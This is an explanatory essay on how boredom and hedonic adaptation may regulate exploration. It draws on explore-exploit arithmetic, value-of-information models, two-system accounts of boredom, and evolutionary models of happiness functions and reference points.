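# Boredom and Hedonic Adaptation as Regulators of Exploration

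## Exploration, boredom and hedonic adaptation explained

Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged but not being so. Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the pleasure or pain that a lasting change in circumstances causes. For example, a pay rise that delights someone in March may go unnoticed by Christmas. Several theories propose that both keep people searching when they could settle, boredom by moving them away from activities that are no longer rewarding or informative, and adaptation by making past gains feel ordinary. If these theories are right, both help determine how much an agent explores. This raises the question of whether boredom or adaptation would be useful to an optimized agent, meaning one whose motivational system has been shaped for performance by a designer, a selection process or the agent itself.

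### Exploring and exploiting

Exploring means trying options to learn how good they are, while exploiting means choosing the option one already believes is best. Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions*, illustrate the choice with an academic who wonders about becoming a baker. Staying in academia means more of the same. Becoming a baker could lead to a happier life or to hard early mornings on low pay, and the academic will never find out which without leaving.

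In a smaller, numerical example, one option gives a reward of 6 in every round. A second, untried option gives either 10 in every round or 0 in every round, with equal chance, and a single trial shows which. An agent that tries the second option first and then sticks with the better one can expect 5 from the trial and 8 from each later round, since it is equally likely to keep getting 10 or to return to the option that gives 6. Over one round, the expected total is 5 for trying the second option and 6 for staying with the first. Over two rounds, the totals are 13 and 12, and over ten rounds they are 77 and 60.

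The horizon is the number of rounds left. The value of information is the expected gain in later choices from what an agent learns by taking an action, beyond the action's immediate reward. Here, exploring raises the expected reward of each later round from 6 to 8, so the value of information is 0 with one round left, 2 with two and 18 with ten. The agent has to weigh this against an immediate loss of 1. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that an agent gives up by continuing its present activity. For an agent taking the sure 6 with ten rounds left, that alternative is worth 77, while staying is worth 60. With one round left, the sure reward is still 6 but the alternative is worth 5, so staying is correct.

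People tend to explore more when they have more choices left. In the Horizon Task, players choose between two slot machines after four compulsory plays, and then have either one free choice or six. A perfect player would add nothing to the value of the less familiar machine when one choice remains, and would add 3 points when six remain. Phelps and colleagues tested about 300 younger and older adults. Both groups valued information more when they had six choices left, though the older adults valued it less throughout. Players also chose more erratically in the longer games, which is a cruder form of exploration because it sometimes leads them to the neglected machine by accident.

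Real life complicates the example in two ways. First, exploring can require almost no sacrifice, as when someone reads restaurant reviews before ordering. *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off with exploitation* (2026) treats this case separately because the reader gives up no immediate reward. Second, payoffs can change over time, which makes the environment non-stationary. If an option that yielded 0 last year may yield 10 now, one trial is no longer enough and the agent has to keep checking. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) traces this point to Richard Sutton's 1990 work on changing mazes, where an agent learns efficiently only if it sometimes gives up some short-run reward to take actions that look inferior.

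The sums above are a simple case of explicit scheduling, which means using a stated rule or calculation to decide when and how much to explore. They involve no feeling, whereas boredom leads a person to try something else without doing any sums.

### Boredom and its neighbours

Most researchers now define boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity", a definition from *The Unengaged Mind* (2012) by John Eastwood and colleagues. This definition requires a wish to engage as well as a failure to do so. Someone who sits on a sofa with no wish to do anything is apathetic, and *In search of boredom* (2023), by Danckert and Elpidorou, treats apathy as a separate condition. Danckert and Elpidorou propose that boredom arises when a person's mental engagement falls outside a desired range. To be bored in this sense, a creature must have some expectation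 of how engaged it should be, keep track of how engaged it is, and compare the two. The account also explains why the same repetitive job bores one worker and suits another.

Boredom is a passing state. Boredom proneness is the trait of becoming bored often and intensely, and findings about the trait may not hold for the state. The state also has no reliable bodily signature. Studies have linked it to both low and high arousal, and in one experiment that Danckert and Elpidorou cite, ratings of restlessness and sleepiness rose together.

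Both too little stimulation and too much unpredictability can cause boredom. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, explain this with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a message is. A string of one letter repeated twenty times has low entropy and holds almost no information. Random noise has high entropy, but a listener can't decode it and so learns nothing from it either. On this view, boredom depends on how much information the listener takes in, which depends on the listener as well as the message. The same lecture may therefore bore both a novice who can't follow it and an expert who already knows the material.

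Fatigue follows effort and eases with rest, whereas a well-rested person with nothing to do can be acutely bored, and more rest doesn't help. Fatigue and boredom are easy to confuse, partly because some theorists explain both by rising opportunity costs. Satiation is having had enough of one thing. Someone who has eaten three slices of cake may not want a fourth but still enjoy coffee and conversation, and may feel content. Boredom, by contrast, is unpleasant by definition, concerns everything a person is doing, and can occur in someone who has had nothing at all.

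Curiosity is the state most closely related to boredom. Seiler and Dan compare boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for a particular dish. A curious person has noticed a gap in their knowledge and seeks the information that fills it, while a bored person wants to get away from what they are doing and may not care what they do next. Curiosity is also pleasant, focuses attention and makes time seem to pass quickly, while boredom is the opposite in each respect. Seiler and Dan class curiosity as a kind of exploitation because it involves drawing information from one source. This usage is awkward because, in the two-option problem, an agent tries the unknown option to learn from it, and curiosity could prompt that trial as readily as boredom could.

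### Adaptation levels, set points and the treadmill

The idea behind hedonic adaptation began in the study of colour vision. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces it from there into psychology and then economics. Helson, an American psychologist, proposed that people judge any stimulus against an adaptation level, which feels neutral and is a weighted average of the stimuli they have met before. Someone used to lifting light boxes finds a ten-kilogram box heavy, but after a month of lifting heavier ones in a warehouse, the same box feels light.

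Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, set out a version that gives recent experience more weight. If X is the level of some good thing and AL the adaptation level, then

AL today = a × (X yesterday) + (1 − a) × (AL yesterday),

where a, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. In the simplest case the feeling is the gap X − AL. They work through a week with a = 0.5, and X might be the number of encyclopedias a salesman sells each day:

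| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (X) | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation level | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Feeling | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Five sales feel good on Tuesday but disappointing on Friday, because there were twelve on Wednesday. Sales then stay at five a day, and the disappointment fades.

Frederick and Loewenstein add two qualifications. First, some things are good without any comparison (their example is pizza), so a realistic model needs a constant for the pleasure of an average instance. Second, a feeling can weaken in two different ways. When the neutral point moves, as in the table, the person still notices small differences around the new level, perhaps more sharply than before. Under desensitization, every response shrinks and the person stops caring about differences. Desensitization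 would therefore hinder an agent that has to choose between options, while a moving neutral point would help it.

Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied Helson's theory to happiness in their 1971 essay *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*. According to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018), the essay argued that people judge their circumstances against their own past, other parts of their lives and, most powerfully, other people. Each improvement raises the standard, so people could stay happy only if their circumstances kept improving. Brickman and Campbell called this a hedonic treadmill. They concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", since a low standard makes nearly everything look good.

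The hedonic treadmill theory combines two claims, that gains do not raise happiness permanently and that people keep striving anyway. Adaptation explains only the first, since a person who knew that every gain would fade might as well stop striving. In the original theory, as Diener, Lucas and Scollon describe it in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), people keep pursuing happiness because they wrongly believe that the next goal will bring it. An agent that correctly forecast its own feelings would lack that reason to keep striving.

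A set point is the level of happiness to which a person tends to return, whereas an adaptation level is an amount of something such as salary, sales or sunshine. The term "set point" dates from 1996, when David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated from twins that the stable part of well-being is about 80% heritable. That figure excludes the ups and downs around the stable part. Helson's theory put the resting point at neutral, but Diener and colleagues concluded that most people's set points are above neutral, differ from person to person and can change. Early readings of a famous study of lottery winners and accident victims had seemed to rule out such change.

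An aspiration level is the standard against which someone judges an outcome good or bad. It depends on past experience, hopes and comparison with neighbours, and it can be higher than anything the person has ever had. Frederick and Loewenstein cite surveys in which the income people regarded as sufficient depended partly on what they expected of the future. In one variant of the treadmill, which *Greater Happiness for a Greater Number* summarises, happiness depends on the gap between what people want and what they have, and progress raises both. This variant has the clearest link to search. An agent that stops at the first option to meet its aspiration level will accept the sure 6 if that level is 5 and try the unknown option if it is 7.

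### Wanting and liking

Whether fading pleasure makes anyone search depends on the difference between liking, the pleasure of having something, and wanting, the motivation to get it. The two usually occur together, but experimenters can separate them. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in brain regions involved in reward. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any reward on their own, but when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed no more sign of enjoying it. Parkinson's patients, whose brains are short of dopamine, rated milkshakes as highly as other people did, even when they were apathetic about getting one.

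These are damaged, drugged or diseased brains, and *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats such splits between wanting and enjoyment as departures from a norm in which wanting works through reward value. Still, they show that one can change without the other, so a measured fall in enjoyment does not establish that a person has become keener to look elsewhere.

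### A learning agent

Computer scientists study the same problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and it tries to maximize the total of future rewards. Amin and colleagues explain that a task without a fixed end calls for a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, so that later rewards count for less. Discounting has much the same effect as a horizon. If the two-option game never ended, trying the unknown option first would be the better choice whenever γ exceeded one third. The agent's estimated value for an action is its current guess at the discounted total that will follow. The prediction error is the gap between what the agent then finds and its estimate, and the agent corrects the estimate by a fraction of that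 gap. In the simplest case, where only the immediate reward matters, an agent that expected 6, received 10 and corrects by half will expect 8 next time. The arithmetic is the same as in the salesman example, with the estimate in place of the adaptation level and the prediction error in place of the feeling.

Objective reward is what the designer wants achieved or, for an animal, what natural selection favours. Subjective reward is the internal signal the agent learns from, and the two can differ. If boredom and hedonic adaptation regulate exploration, they do so by changing subjective reward. The option still yields 6, but the agent's response to the 6 declines.

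### Four possible answers

An optimized agent might keep boredom and adaptation much as they are, because they respond to a changing world in ways no designer could fully specify. It might keep the signals but change their strength, their timing or how much they hurt. It might replace them with explicit scheduling, on the grounds that a calculation can do the same work with fewer mistakes and no misery. Or the question may be mistaken, because these states do not regulate exploration and merely accompany something else, such as failing attention. Someone who held this last view could draw on Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson's *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018), which traces boredom to deficits of attention and of meaning, either of which can produce it without the other. But the paper does not go as far as this view, since it also discusses when boredom moves people to seek interesting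 or enjoyable activities.

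## The case that boredom signals the value of looking elsewhere

### Effort as a felt opportunity cost

The argument that boredom is a useful signal grew out of work on mental effort. According to one older explanation, hard thinking becomes tiring because it uses up a fuel, perhaps glucose. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, point out that vision is among the brain's largest users of glucose, so on this explanation recognising faces should be more tiring than multi-digit arithmetic. In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed instead that the feeling of effort measures opportunity cost. Attention and working memory can be used for many tasks, but only a few at once, so using them for one task leaves less for others. Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, quote the proposal's description of effort as "the conscious,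 experienced measurement of the costs" of carrying on.

*Feeling the force* illustrates the proposal with daydreaming, which is always available and immediately rewarding. A demanding task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so it has a higher opportunity cost and feels more effortful. If the task's reward is fixed, the balance between cost and reward also worsens over time, and people eventually withdraw their effort.

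Holton and Holton object that this account conflates two kinds of cost. Suppose a difficult book is worth 10 to a member of a book club, and television is worth 5. Reading feels effortful at first. Half an hour later the book is gripping and worth 15, and reading no longer feels effortful, although television is still worth 5. In this case effort depends on how the activity compares with the alternative. But someone cycling up a steep hill to a party will still feel the effort after learning that the party is better than expected. They also observe that some costs produce no feeling of effort. A child who watches television instead of doing homework gives up something valuable, yet watching is effortless. Holton and Holton conclude that effort is the experience of resisting a signal such as hunger, pain or boredom.

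This conclusion is compatible with boredom signaling opportunity cost, since effort would then be what it takes to ignore the signal. Boredom also fits the example of the book better than that of the hill, because it disappears once the activity becomes good enough. The child is harder to explain, because homework may be worth far more than television, yet the child watching television isn't bored. If boredom signals opportunity costs, it must signal only some of them, and a theory has to specify which.

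### Reward plus the value of information

Agrawal and colleagues propose that boredom tracks the value of exploring. In their model, the full worth of an action is

Q + VOI,

where Q is the action's estimated value on present knowledge, and VOI is the value of information. They then split the second term in two:

VOI = Gain × Need.

Gain is how much the result would improve the agent's choice the next time it faces the same situation, averaged over the possible results. Need is how many more times the agent expects to face that situation, with later occasions counting for less. In the earlier choice between a sure 6 and an untried option that yields either 10 or 0, a trial has an even chance of revealing an improvement of 4, so the Gain is 2. With ten rounds left, nine choices remain after the trial, so the Need is 9 and the value of information is 18, as before. Because the formula multiplies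 the two, information has no value if it would not change the agent's choice or if the situation will never recur.

On this theory, boredom is the feeling of forgoing the value of information by staying with the current task, while fatigue comes from the value of stopping to process what one already knows. Someone who has learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through positions without playing another game. Resting rats seem to do something similar when the brain cells that represent places in a maze fire again in sequence. Tasks that a person is still mastering should therefore be tiring, and easy, repetitive tasks should be boring.

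People's reports don't always separate boredom from fatigue. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment by Milyavskaya and colleagues in which passively watching numbers, a task meant to bore people, raised reported fatigue more than a task meant to demand effort. They tentatively suggest that the rating scale, which ran from "fatigued" to "energized", may have misled people, or that mind-wandering may have tired the bored participants.

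### A neglected option that drifts

Agrawal and colleagues use a choice between two slot-machine arms to illustrate how boredom could grow. The steady arm always pays 1. The drifting arm pays its current value, which starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 every round with equal chance. The agent begins by playing the steady arm and can't see how the other arm's value changes.

The drifting arm's average payment stays at 0 because rises and falls are equally likely, but the range of possible values widens. After two unobserved rounds, the arm has a 25% chance of being at 2, a 50% chance of being at 0 and a 25% chance of being at −2. If a trial reveals a 2, the agent gains by switching, since the arm now pays 1 more than the steady arm and is as likely to rise as to fall from there. Otherwise, the agent goes back to the steady arm. The Gain is therefore 25% of 1, or 0.25.

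Agrawal and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9 and a game with no fixed end, so the Need is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. Playing the steady arm forever is worth 10, which is 1 now and 9 later. Trying the drifting arm once is worth an average of 0 now and 9 later, plus the value of information.

| Unobserved rounds | Possible values of the drifting arm | Gain | VOI | Worth of trying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
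| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 11.25 |
| 3 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 11.25 |
| 4 | −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 | 0.44 | 3.94 | 12.94 |

Staying is better in the first two rows. After a single round, the drifting arm can at most equal the steady one, so trying it could not improve any later choice. From the third row onwards, trying the drifting arm is worth more than the 10 from staying, even though its average reward is still 0. These calculations assume an agent that learns an arm's value from one trial and then always picks the better arm. The simulated agent in the paper chooses partly at random, so its figures differ, but the value of its neglected arm rises in the same way.

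The agent should eventually leave the steady arm because its uncertainty about the alternative grows. The steady arm's reward stays the same, and its value of information was zero from the start. Checking the alternative once removes the uncertainty, which then builds up again, so an agent following this rule alternates between long spells of exploiting and brief checks.

A longer horizon raises the Need. With ten rounds left and no discounting, nine choices follow a trial, so the Need is again 9 and a trial is worthwhile after two unobserved rounds. With two rounds left, the Need is only 1, and by the same calculation a trial becomes worthwhile only after the arm has drifted for fourteen rounds. Agrawal and colleagues simulated horizons of two and ten rounds and found that the agent with the longer horizon chose the uncertain arm more often. People in the Horizon Task show the same pattern.

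### Easy tasks, hard tasks and repetition

The formula can also explain why tasks that are too easy or too hard can be boring. A mastered task is like the steady arm, since its results never change what the person believes. An impossible task may keep producing surprises, but if they follow no pattern, they give the person no reason to act differently next time. The Gain is zero in both cases. The results of a moderately difficult task still improve later choices. If the task is also rewarding, both Q and VOI are high. Agrawal and colleagues identify this combination with flow, the state of full absorption in an activity.

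This differs slightly from Seiler and Dan's entropy account, in which boredom depends on how much information a person takes in. A page of strangers' telephone numbers contains plenty of information a reader could absorb, but almost none of it would improve a later decision, so the Gain is near zero and the page should be boring.

In this model, repetition makes an activity boring for two reasons. As the person learns the activity, the value of further information about it falls. Meanwhile, the alternatives may have changed, so the value of information about them rises. The second reason applies only in a non-stationary environment. If the drifting arm were fixed at a known value, the agent could play the steady arm forever without gaining more reason to switch.

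Westgate and Wilson's *Boring thoughts and bored minds* attributes boredom to failures of attention or meaning. Attention fails when an activity's demands do not match the mental resources available for it. Meaning fails when the activity does not match the person's valued goals, or when the person has no such goals. The dissertation *Why Boredom is Interesting* reports an experiment in which producing either failure separately led to boredom.

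Agrawal and colleagues try to fit both components into their formula. They treat meaning as reward, so a task that serves no goal has a low Q. This would explain why people find the same task less boring when their performance earns money for charity. A task that is too demanding has a low Q because the person will probably fail. A task that is too easy leaves spare capacity that the person could use to gain other rewards, which may be why workers in dull jobs read novels or write letters on the side.

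The fit is imperfect because Q and VOI add together. If boredom depends on their total, a high enough reward should make up for having nothing to learn, so no sufficiently well-paid job could be boring. If boredom depends on the value of information alone, well-paid monotony can be boring, but a donation to charity should make no difference, since it teaches the worker nothing. Westgate and Wilson's model avoids this difficulty because a failure of either of its two components is enough to cause boredom. But those components do not by themselves explain why an activity that was absorbing an hour ago no longer is, whereas the drifting arm explains the change and provides a way to calculate its size.

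### Saving attention

An agent could make these calculations deliberately and act on the answer, without any boredom. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein (2023), in *Cognition*, give a reason why people don't. Deliberating about where to direct attention uses that same attention. Someone who stopped for six seconds in every minute to consider whether to carry on would lose a tenth of their working time. Deciding how often to stop would take further thought. The loss is permanent because unused attention can't be stored for later.

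Looking for better opportunities takes less effort if an automatic process does it and interrupts only when it finds signs of one. *The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023) describes boredom as one of the feelings that arise automatically but work through voluntary choice. A loud bang captures attention involuntarily, whereas boredom makes the present activity less appealing and leaves the person to decide whether to continue. An air traffic controller can therefore be bored and still watch the screen.

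Chater, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, in *Boredom and Flow*, turn this into a model with two systems. The explicit system is slow, conscious and makes the final decision. The implicit system is quick and uses no attention, but it judges by crude associations with cues in the surroundings. Each forecasts what the person would get by searching for another activity, and the best available forecast is a weighted average of the two. Since the explicit system has only its own forecast, the implicit system has to change the decision indirectly, by adding a pleasant or unpleasant feeling to the present activity. The feeling that leads the explicit system to the right choice is

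h = (weight of implicit forecast ÷ weight of explicit forecast) × (value of present activity − implicit forecast).

Suppose the present activity is worth 6, the explicit forecast for searching is 5, the implicit forecast is 10 and the two forecasts deserve equal weight. Their average is 7.5, so the person ought to search, but they would stay if they used the explicit forecast alone. The formula gives a feeling, h, of −4, which lowers the felt value of the activity from 6 to 2. This is below the explicit forecast of 5, so the person leaves. If the implicit forecast deserved only a fifth of the weight, the average would be 6 and the person should be indifferent. The feeling would then be −1, which lowers the felt value to 5, equal to the explicit forecast, so the person is indifferent. When the activity is better than the implicit forecast, h is positive, which corresponds to flow in the model.

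A signal that relies on crude cues will sometimes be wrong. Boredom may pull a student away from important revision, or flow may keep a programmer on an absorbing puzzle long after something else has become more urgent. Chater and colleagues accept that both feelings create problems of self-control, in which the explicit system has to override the feeling. They argue that these mistakes do less harm than constant deliberation would. This argument depends on deliberation and work drawing on the same limited resource. An agent that could assign a separate processor to deciding what to do next would gain much less from an automatic signal.

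### Why the signal is unpleasant

The two-system model explains why the signal is a feeling. People have to compare very different things, such as finishing a letter, eating lunch and avoiding embarrassment. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein suggest that pleasure and pain provide a common currency for doing this, much as prices do in an economy. A signal without pleasure or pain would not influence the choice. *The bright side of boredom* adds that apathy, dislike and frustration could not serve the same function as boredom. A frustrated person, for instance, may still want the blocked goal.

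Findings on mental effort give some support to the idea that unpleasantness is what motivates people. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports an experiment in which people doing a memory task repeatedly rated how much effort it required and how much discomfort it caused. Effort ratings tended to fall as the task went on, while discomfort rose. Discomfort during the task, but not effort, predicted how willing people were to repeat it. Merely knowing that the task was demanding, if that is what the effort ratings captured, seems to have had little influence on what people wanted to do next. However, the experiment was about effort, and boredom may work differently.

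But a choice depends only on the difference in value between the options. Subtracting 4 from the value of the present activity has the same effect as adding 4 to the value of searching, so a pleasant pull towards novelty could in principle replace an unpleasant push. One reply is that a pull needs a target. Curiosity has one, but *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* describes boredom as an undirected push. A person stuck in a waiting room may have no particular alternative in mind for curiosity to make attractive, but they are certainly aware of the present activity, and a penalty can attach to that.

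This reply justifies making the present activity less attractive, but it doesn't show that the activity has to become unpleasant. If everything a person did felt 10 points better, the comparisons between activities would stay the same, and boredom might feel like a mild decline in enjoyment.

### Calculation or rule of thumb

No brain is likely to calculate the value of information exactly. To find the Gain, an agent has to consider every possible result of an action, work out how each would change its later choices and average the improvements. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable in most tasks. Their formula is itself an approximation, because it counts only what the agent would gain from one look, not what it might learn from further looks. It also compares looking now with never looking, and leaves out the option of looking a little later. In the drifting-arm example,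 trying the arm after two unobserved rounds is worth 11.25, while collecting two more payments of 1 before trying it is worth 12.4. A signal that sent the agent away as soon as the value of information exceeded what the agent would give up by looking would therefore come too early here.

Simpler rules can stand in for the calculation, including formulas that count how often the agent has tried each option. For a world that changes, Agrawal and colleagues use

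VOI = U × (1 − e^(−kN)),

where N is the number of trials since the agent last visited a place, k is how quickly it expects the place to change, and U is the most that a visit could be worth. This requires little more than a clock for each place. They tested it in a simulated maze with a reward of 1 at one end and 5 at the other, shuffling the two every five trials. With U set to 5 and k to 0.05, the value of a visit climbs to 1.1 after five trials away. With k at 0.5 it reaches 4.6, and with k at 0 it never recovers after the first visit. The agent earned most at the middle setting, presumably because an agent with k at 0 had no incentive to check for changes and one with k at 0.5 kept leaving the better reward to check on the worse. A signal of this kind is therefore useful only if its speed roughly matches the rate at which the world changes.

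Boredom might also follow some cue from the present task. *Same Same but Different* proposes that boredom arises when a person has minimized reward prediction error, so that outcomes match expectations. This cue is simple to track and works for tasks that are too easy. It fails for a stream of random numbers, where the errors stay large but there is nothing to learn. A better cue would be whether the errors are still shrinking. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments by Geana's group in which boredom was higher when prediction errors were changing less. If the brain uses such a cue, boredom only approximates the value of information, and it will mislead people when the cue doesn't match that value.

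### Predictions that a fall in reward does not make

Opportunity cost depends on the alternatives to an activity as well as on the activity itself. Under a simpler theory, people would become bored when an activity became less rewarding, whatever the alternatives. In *Rich environments, dull experiences*, Struk, Scholer and colleagues (2020) tested whether alternatives affect boredom. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypothesis and methods in advance. They asked 228 students to sit in a room for 15 minutes with only their thoughts for entertainment. Some sat in a bare room, and others in a room with an open laptop, a half-built Lego car, an unfinished jigsaw, paper and crayons, none of which they were allowed to touch. A hidden camera recorded whether they obeyed.

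Among those who followed the rules, boredom averaged 4.5 out of 9 in the well-stocked room and 3.6 in the bare one, a modest difference of 0.39 standard deviations. About a quarter of the people in the well-stocked room broke the rules, compared with about a sixth in the bare room, but including them barely changed the result. The task was the same in both rooms, so a fall in its reward can't easily explain why one group was more bored. Chater and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern. If a laptop on the desk raises the implicit forecast in the earlier example from 10 to 12, the feeling falls from −4 to −6, even though the activity is still worth 6.

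The experiment is limited evidence for two reasons. People in the well-stocked room did not report a significantly stronger wish to do something, as we would expect if boredom motivates people to seek an alternative. The objects may also have been distracting. It is harder to follow a train of thought while looking at an unfinished jigsaw, and Westgate and Wilson argue that a failure of attention is enough to cause boredom. An older experiment by Damrad-Frye and Laird is ambiguous in the same way. They found that background noise made people more bored with a comprehension task. Chater and colleagues interpret the noise as a cue that other activities are available, while Agrawal and colleagues think it made the task too demanding.

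Even if distraction played no part, the result would support opportunity cost in general more than the value of information. Students already know what a laptop is for, so they could have wanted it for its familiar rewards. The marginal value theorem in foraging theory compares alternatives in this way, without giving any value to information. Under this rule, an animal should leave a patch of food when the yield drops below the average available elsewhere.

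Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem*, built a model to separate information from reward. Each patch produces numbers around a hidden average, and the agent earns more the better it predicts them. The longer it stays, the better it predicts and the more it earns, but the less it learns from each new number. The patches' averages all come from a single wider distribution, and the agent earns an extra reward for learning the centre of that distribution. For the same expected error, an eleventh number from the current patch is about a tenth as informative about the wider distribution as a first number from a new patch.

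An agent that takes this into account leaves patches while they are still becoming more rewarding. In 5,000 simulations, it learned the wider average sooner than an agent that stayed in each patch to the end, and under some settings it also earned more than an agent that considered only local reward. It left early patches quickly and stayed longer in later ones, when it had less to learn from moving. A person who behaved like this would quit a job just as they were becoming good at it, which a fall in reward could not explain. *A Primer on the Role of Boredom in Self-Controlled Sports and Exercise* describes a related finding that people who get bored during a pleasant experience seem to switch to unpleasant ones. The new experience might be informative, but it is hard to see as a better reward in the ordinary sense.

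The model of Agrawal and colleagues also implies that boredom should depend on how much time a person has left to use what they learn. A temporary worker with one afternoon left in an office has little use for learning about its other jobs, so they should find an hour of filing less boring than a colleague who is staying another year would. The Horizon Task supports the related prediction that people explore more when they have more choices left, but it measures which machine they pick, not how bored they are.

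## The case that hedonic adaptation helps agents choose and learn

The pleasure of a pay rise fades even though the extra money stays useful, so it isn't obvious how the fading helps an agent. Some economists argue that feelings can register only a limited number of differences, so an agent would compare its options more accurately if the scale of its feelings moved with its circumstances. A separate argument, from reinforcement learning, is that an agent learns faster when it judges each reward against what it expected and what it aspires to.

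### A scale with ten steps

Suppose an agent can feel ten levels of satisfaction, and rewards range from 0 to 100. If the levels divide that range evenly, each covers ten points. Rewards of 62 and 68 then feel the same, and the agent can only guess between them. If the same ten levels cover only the range from 60 to 70, each is one point wide, and 68 feels six levels better than 62. But 20 and 55 now feel equally bad, and 75 feels as good as 95. This does no harm while the agent's choices all lie between 60 and 70, but the scale has to move again when the available rewards change. For an agent used to choosing among rewards of around 25, a reward of 62 would have felt as good as possible, but it feels mediocre once the scale has moved to cover 60 to 70.

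Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare this to measuring an unknown voltage. The needle may not move at all if the meter's range is too high, and it sticks at the top if the range is too low.

### Where the steepest part should be

Rayo and Becker (2007) model this idea in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*. Their agent is a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. It chooses an action, such as climbing a particular tree, and the amount it collects depends on the choice and on luck. A happiness function converts the amount into a feeling, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected happiness. Rayo and Becker then ask which happiness function would make the agent collect the most fruit, assuming that natural selection favours that function.

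Rayo and Becker give the agent two limitations. Its happiness must lie between 0 and 1, because a body can produce only so much feeling. And if two actions differ in expected happiness by less than a small threshold, the agent can't tell them apart and chooses at random. In a 2005 draft, Rayo and Becker explain why both limitations are necessary. Without the threshold, any function that gave more happiness for more fruit would lead to the same choices. Without the bounds, the function could be so steep that even a tiny difference in fruit changed happiness by more than the threshold. With both, the function can't be steep everywhere, so it should be steep over the range of outcomes the agent is choosing between.

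For example, suppose the best tree yields 68 pieces of fruit on average and the next best yields 62. Both yields vary by chance in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 pieces, the expected happiness is 0.68 for the better tree and 0.62 for the other, a difference of 0.06. Now suppose instead that happiness is 1 when the agent collects at least 65 pieces and 0 otherwise. The better tree yields at least 65 pieces about 62% of the time and the other about 38% of the time, so the difference in expected happiness is 0.24. An agent that can't detect differences smaller than 0.1 could therefore tell the trees apart only in the second case.

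Rayo and Becker prove that the best happiness function in their model is a single step. In the example, any yield above 65 is more likely to come from the better tree, and any yield below 65 from the worse one. The gap in expected happiness is therefore widest when every yield above 65 brings full happiness and every yield below it brings none. As the threshold gets smaller, the agent can distinguish the best action from closer rivals, and the ideal position of the step approaches the best action's average yield. The agent then feels good only when it gets at least that average.

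People feel more than two levels of happiness. Rayo and Becker show that a smoother happiness function results if feelings have no fixed bounds but strain the body more the further they are from a neutral level. Depending on how quickly the strain rises, the best function ranges from a straight line to an S-shaped curve that is steep around the reference point and flatter further away.

### Why the reference point moves

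If a good season raises the two trees' yields to 168 and 162, a step at 65 is useless, because either tree brings full happiness almost every time. The step has to move to 165. In Rayo and Becker's simplest case, conditions drift at random from day to day, so yesterday's yield is the best forecast of today's and therefore the best reference point. This is the adaptation level in Frederick and Loewenstein's formula when the speed of adaptation is 1. When the effects of past conditions last longer, the reference point depends on a weighted average of earlier yields.

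As a result, an agent that always makes the best choice is happy only when luck gives it a higher yield than forecast. Its expected happiness stays the same from day to day, even as its yields improve. Hedonic adaptation therefore follows from the model without any assumption that pleasure wears out.

The same reasoning explains why people compare themselves with others. A drought affects everyone, so other people's yields help show whether a poor day came from a bad choice or bad conditions. In one version of the model, the agent adapts to other people's success as well as its own, because its reference point is its own yield yesterday plus the change in everyone's average yield since then. If the agent collected 60 yesterday and the average has risen from 50 to 55, today's reference point is 65. If the average then stays at 55, tomorrow's reference point is whatever the agent collects today.

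An agent that understood hedonic adaptation might hold back today so that tomorrow's reference point would be easier to beat. Rayo and Becker find that this can benefit the agent if the reference point depends mechanically on past yields, but not if it depends on what the agent could have achieved, which holding back doesn't change.

### A rule for moving the scale

Rayo and Becker work out where the reference point should be, but they don't explain how a brain would put it there. In *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022) propose a mechanism in which satisfaction rises by one level with each threshold that a reward exceeds. An agent choosing between two rewards from the same distribution makes mistakes only when both fall between the same two thresholds, because it then has to guess.

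The agent makes the fewest mistakes when a reward is equally likely to fall into any of the intervals between thresholds. With N thresholds in those positions, it chooses the worse option with probability

1 ÷ (2 × (N + 1)).

Rewards in this example are equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 70. If the ten-step scale's nine thresholds are spread over 0 to 100, all the rewards fall in the same interval, and the agent picks the worse of two rewards half the time. Re-centring the scale on 60 to 70 reduces the error rate to 5%.

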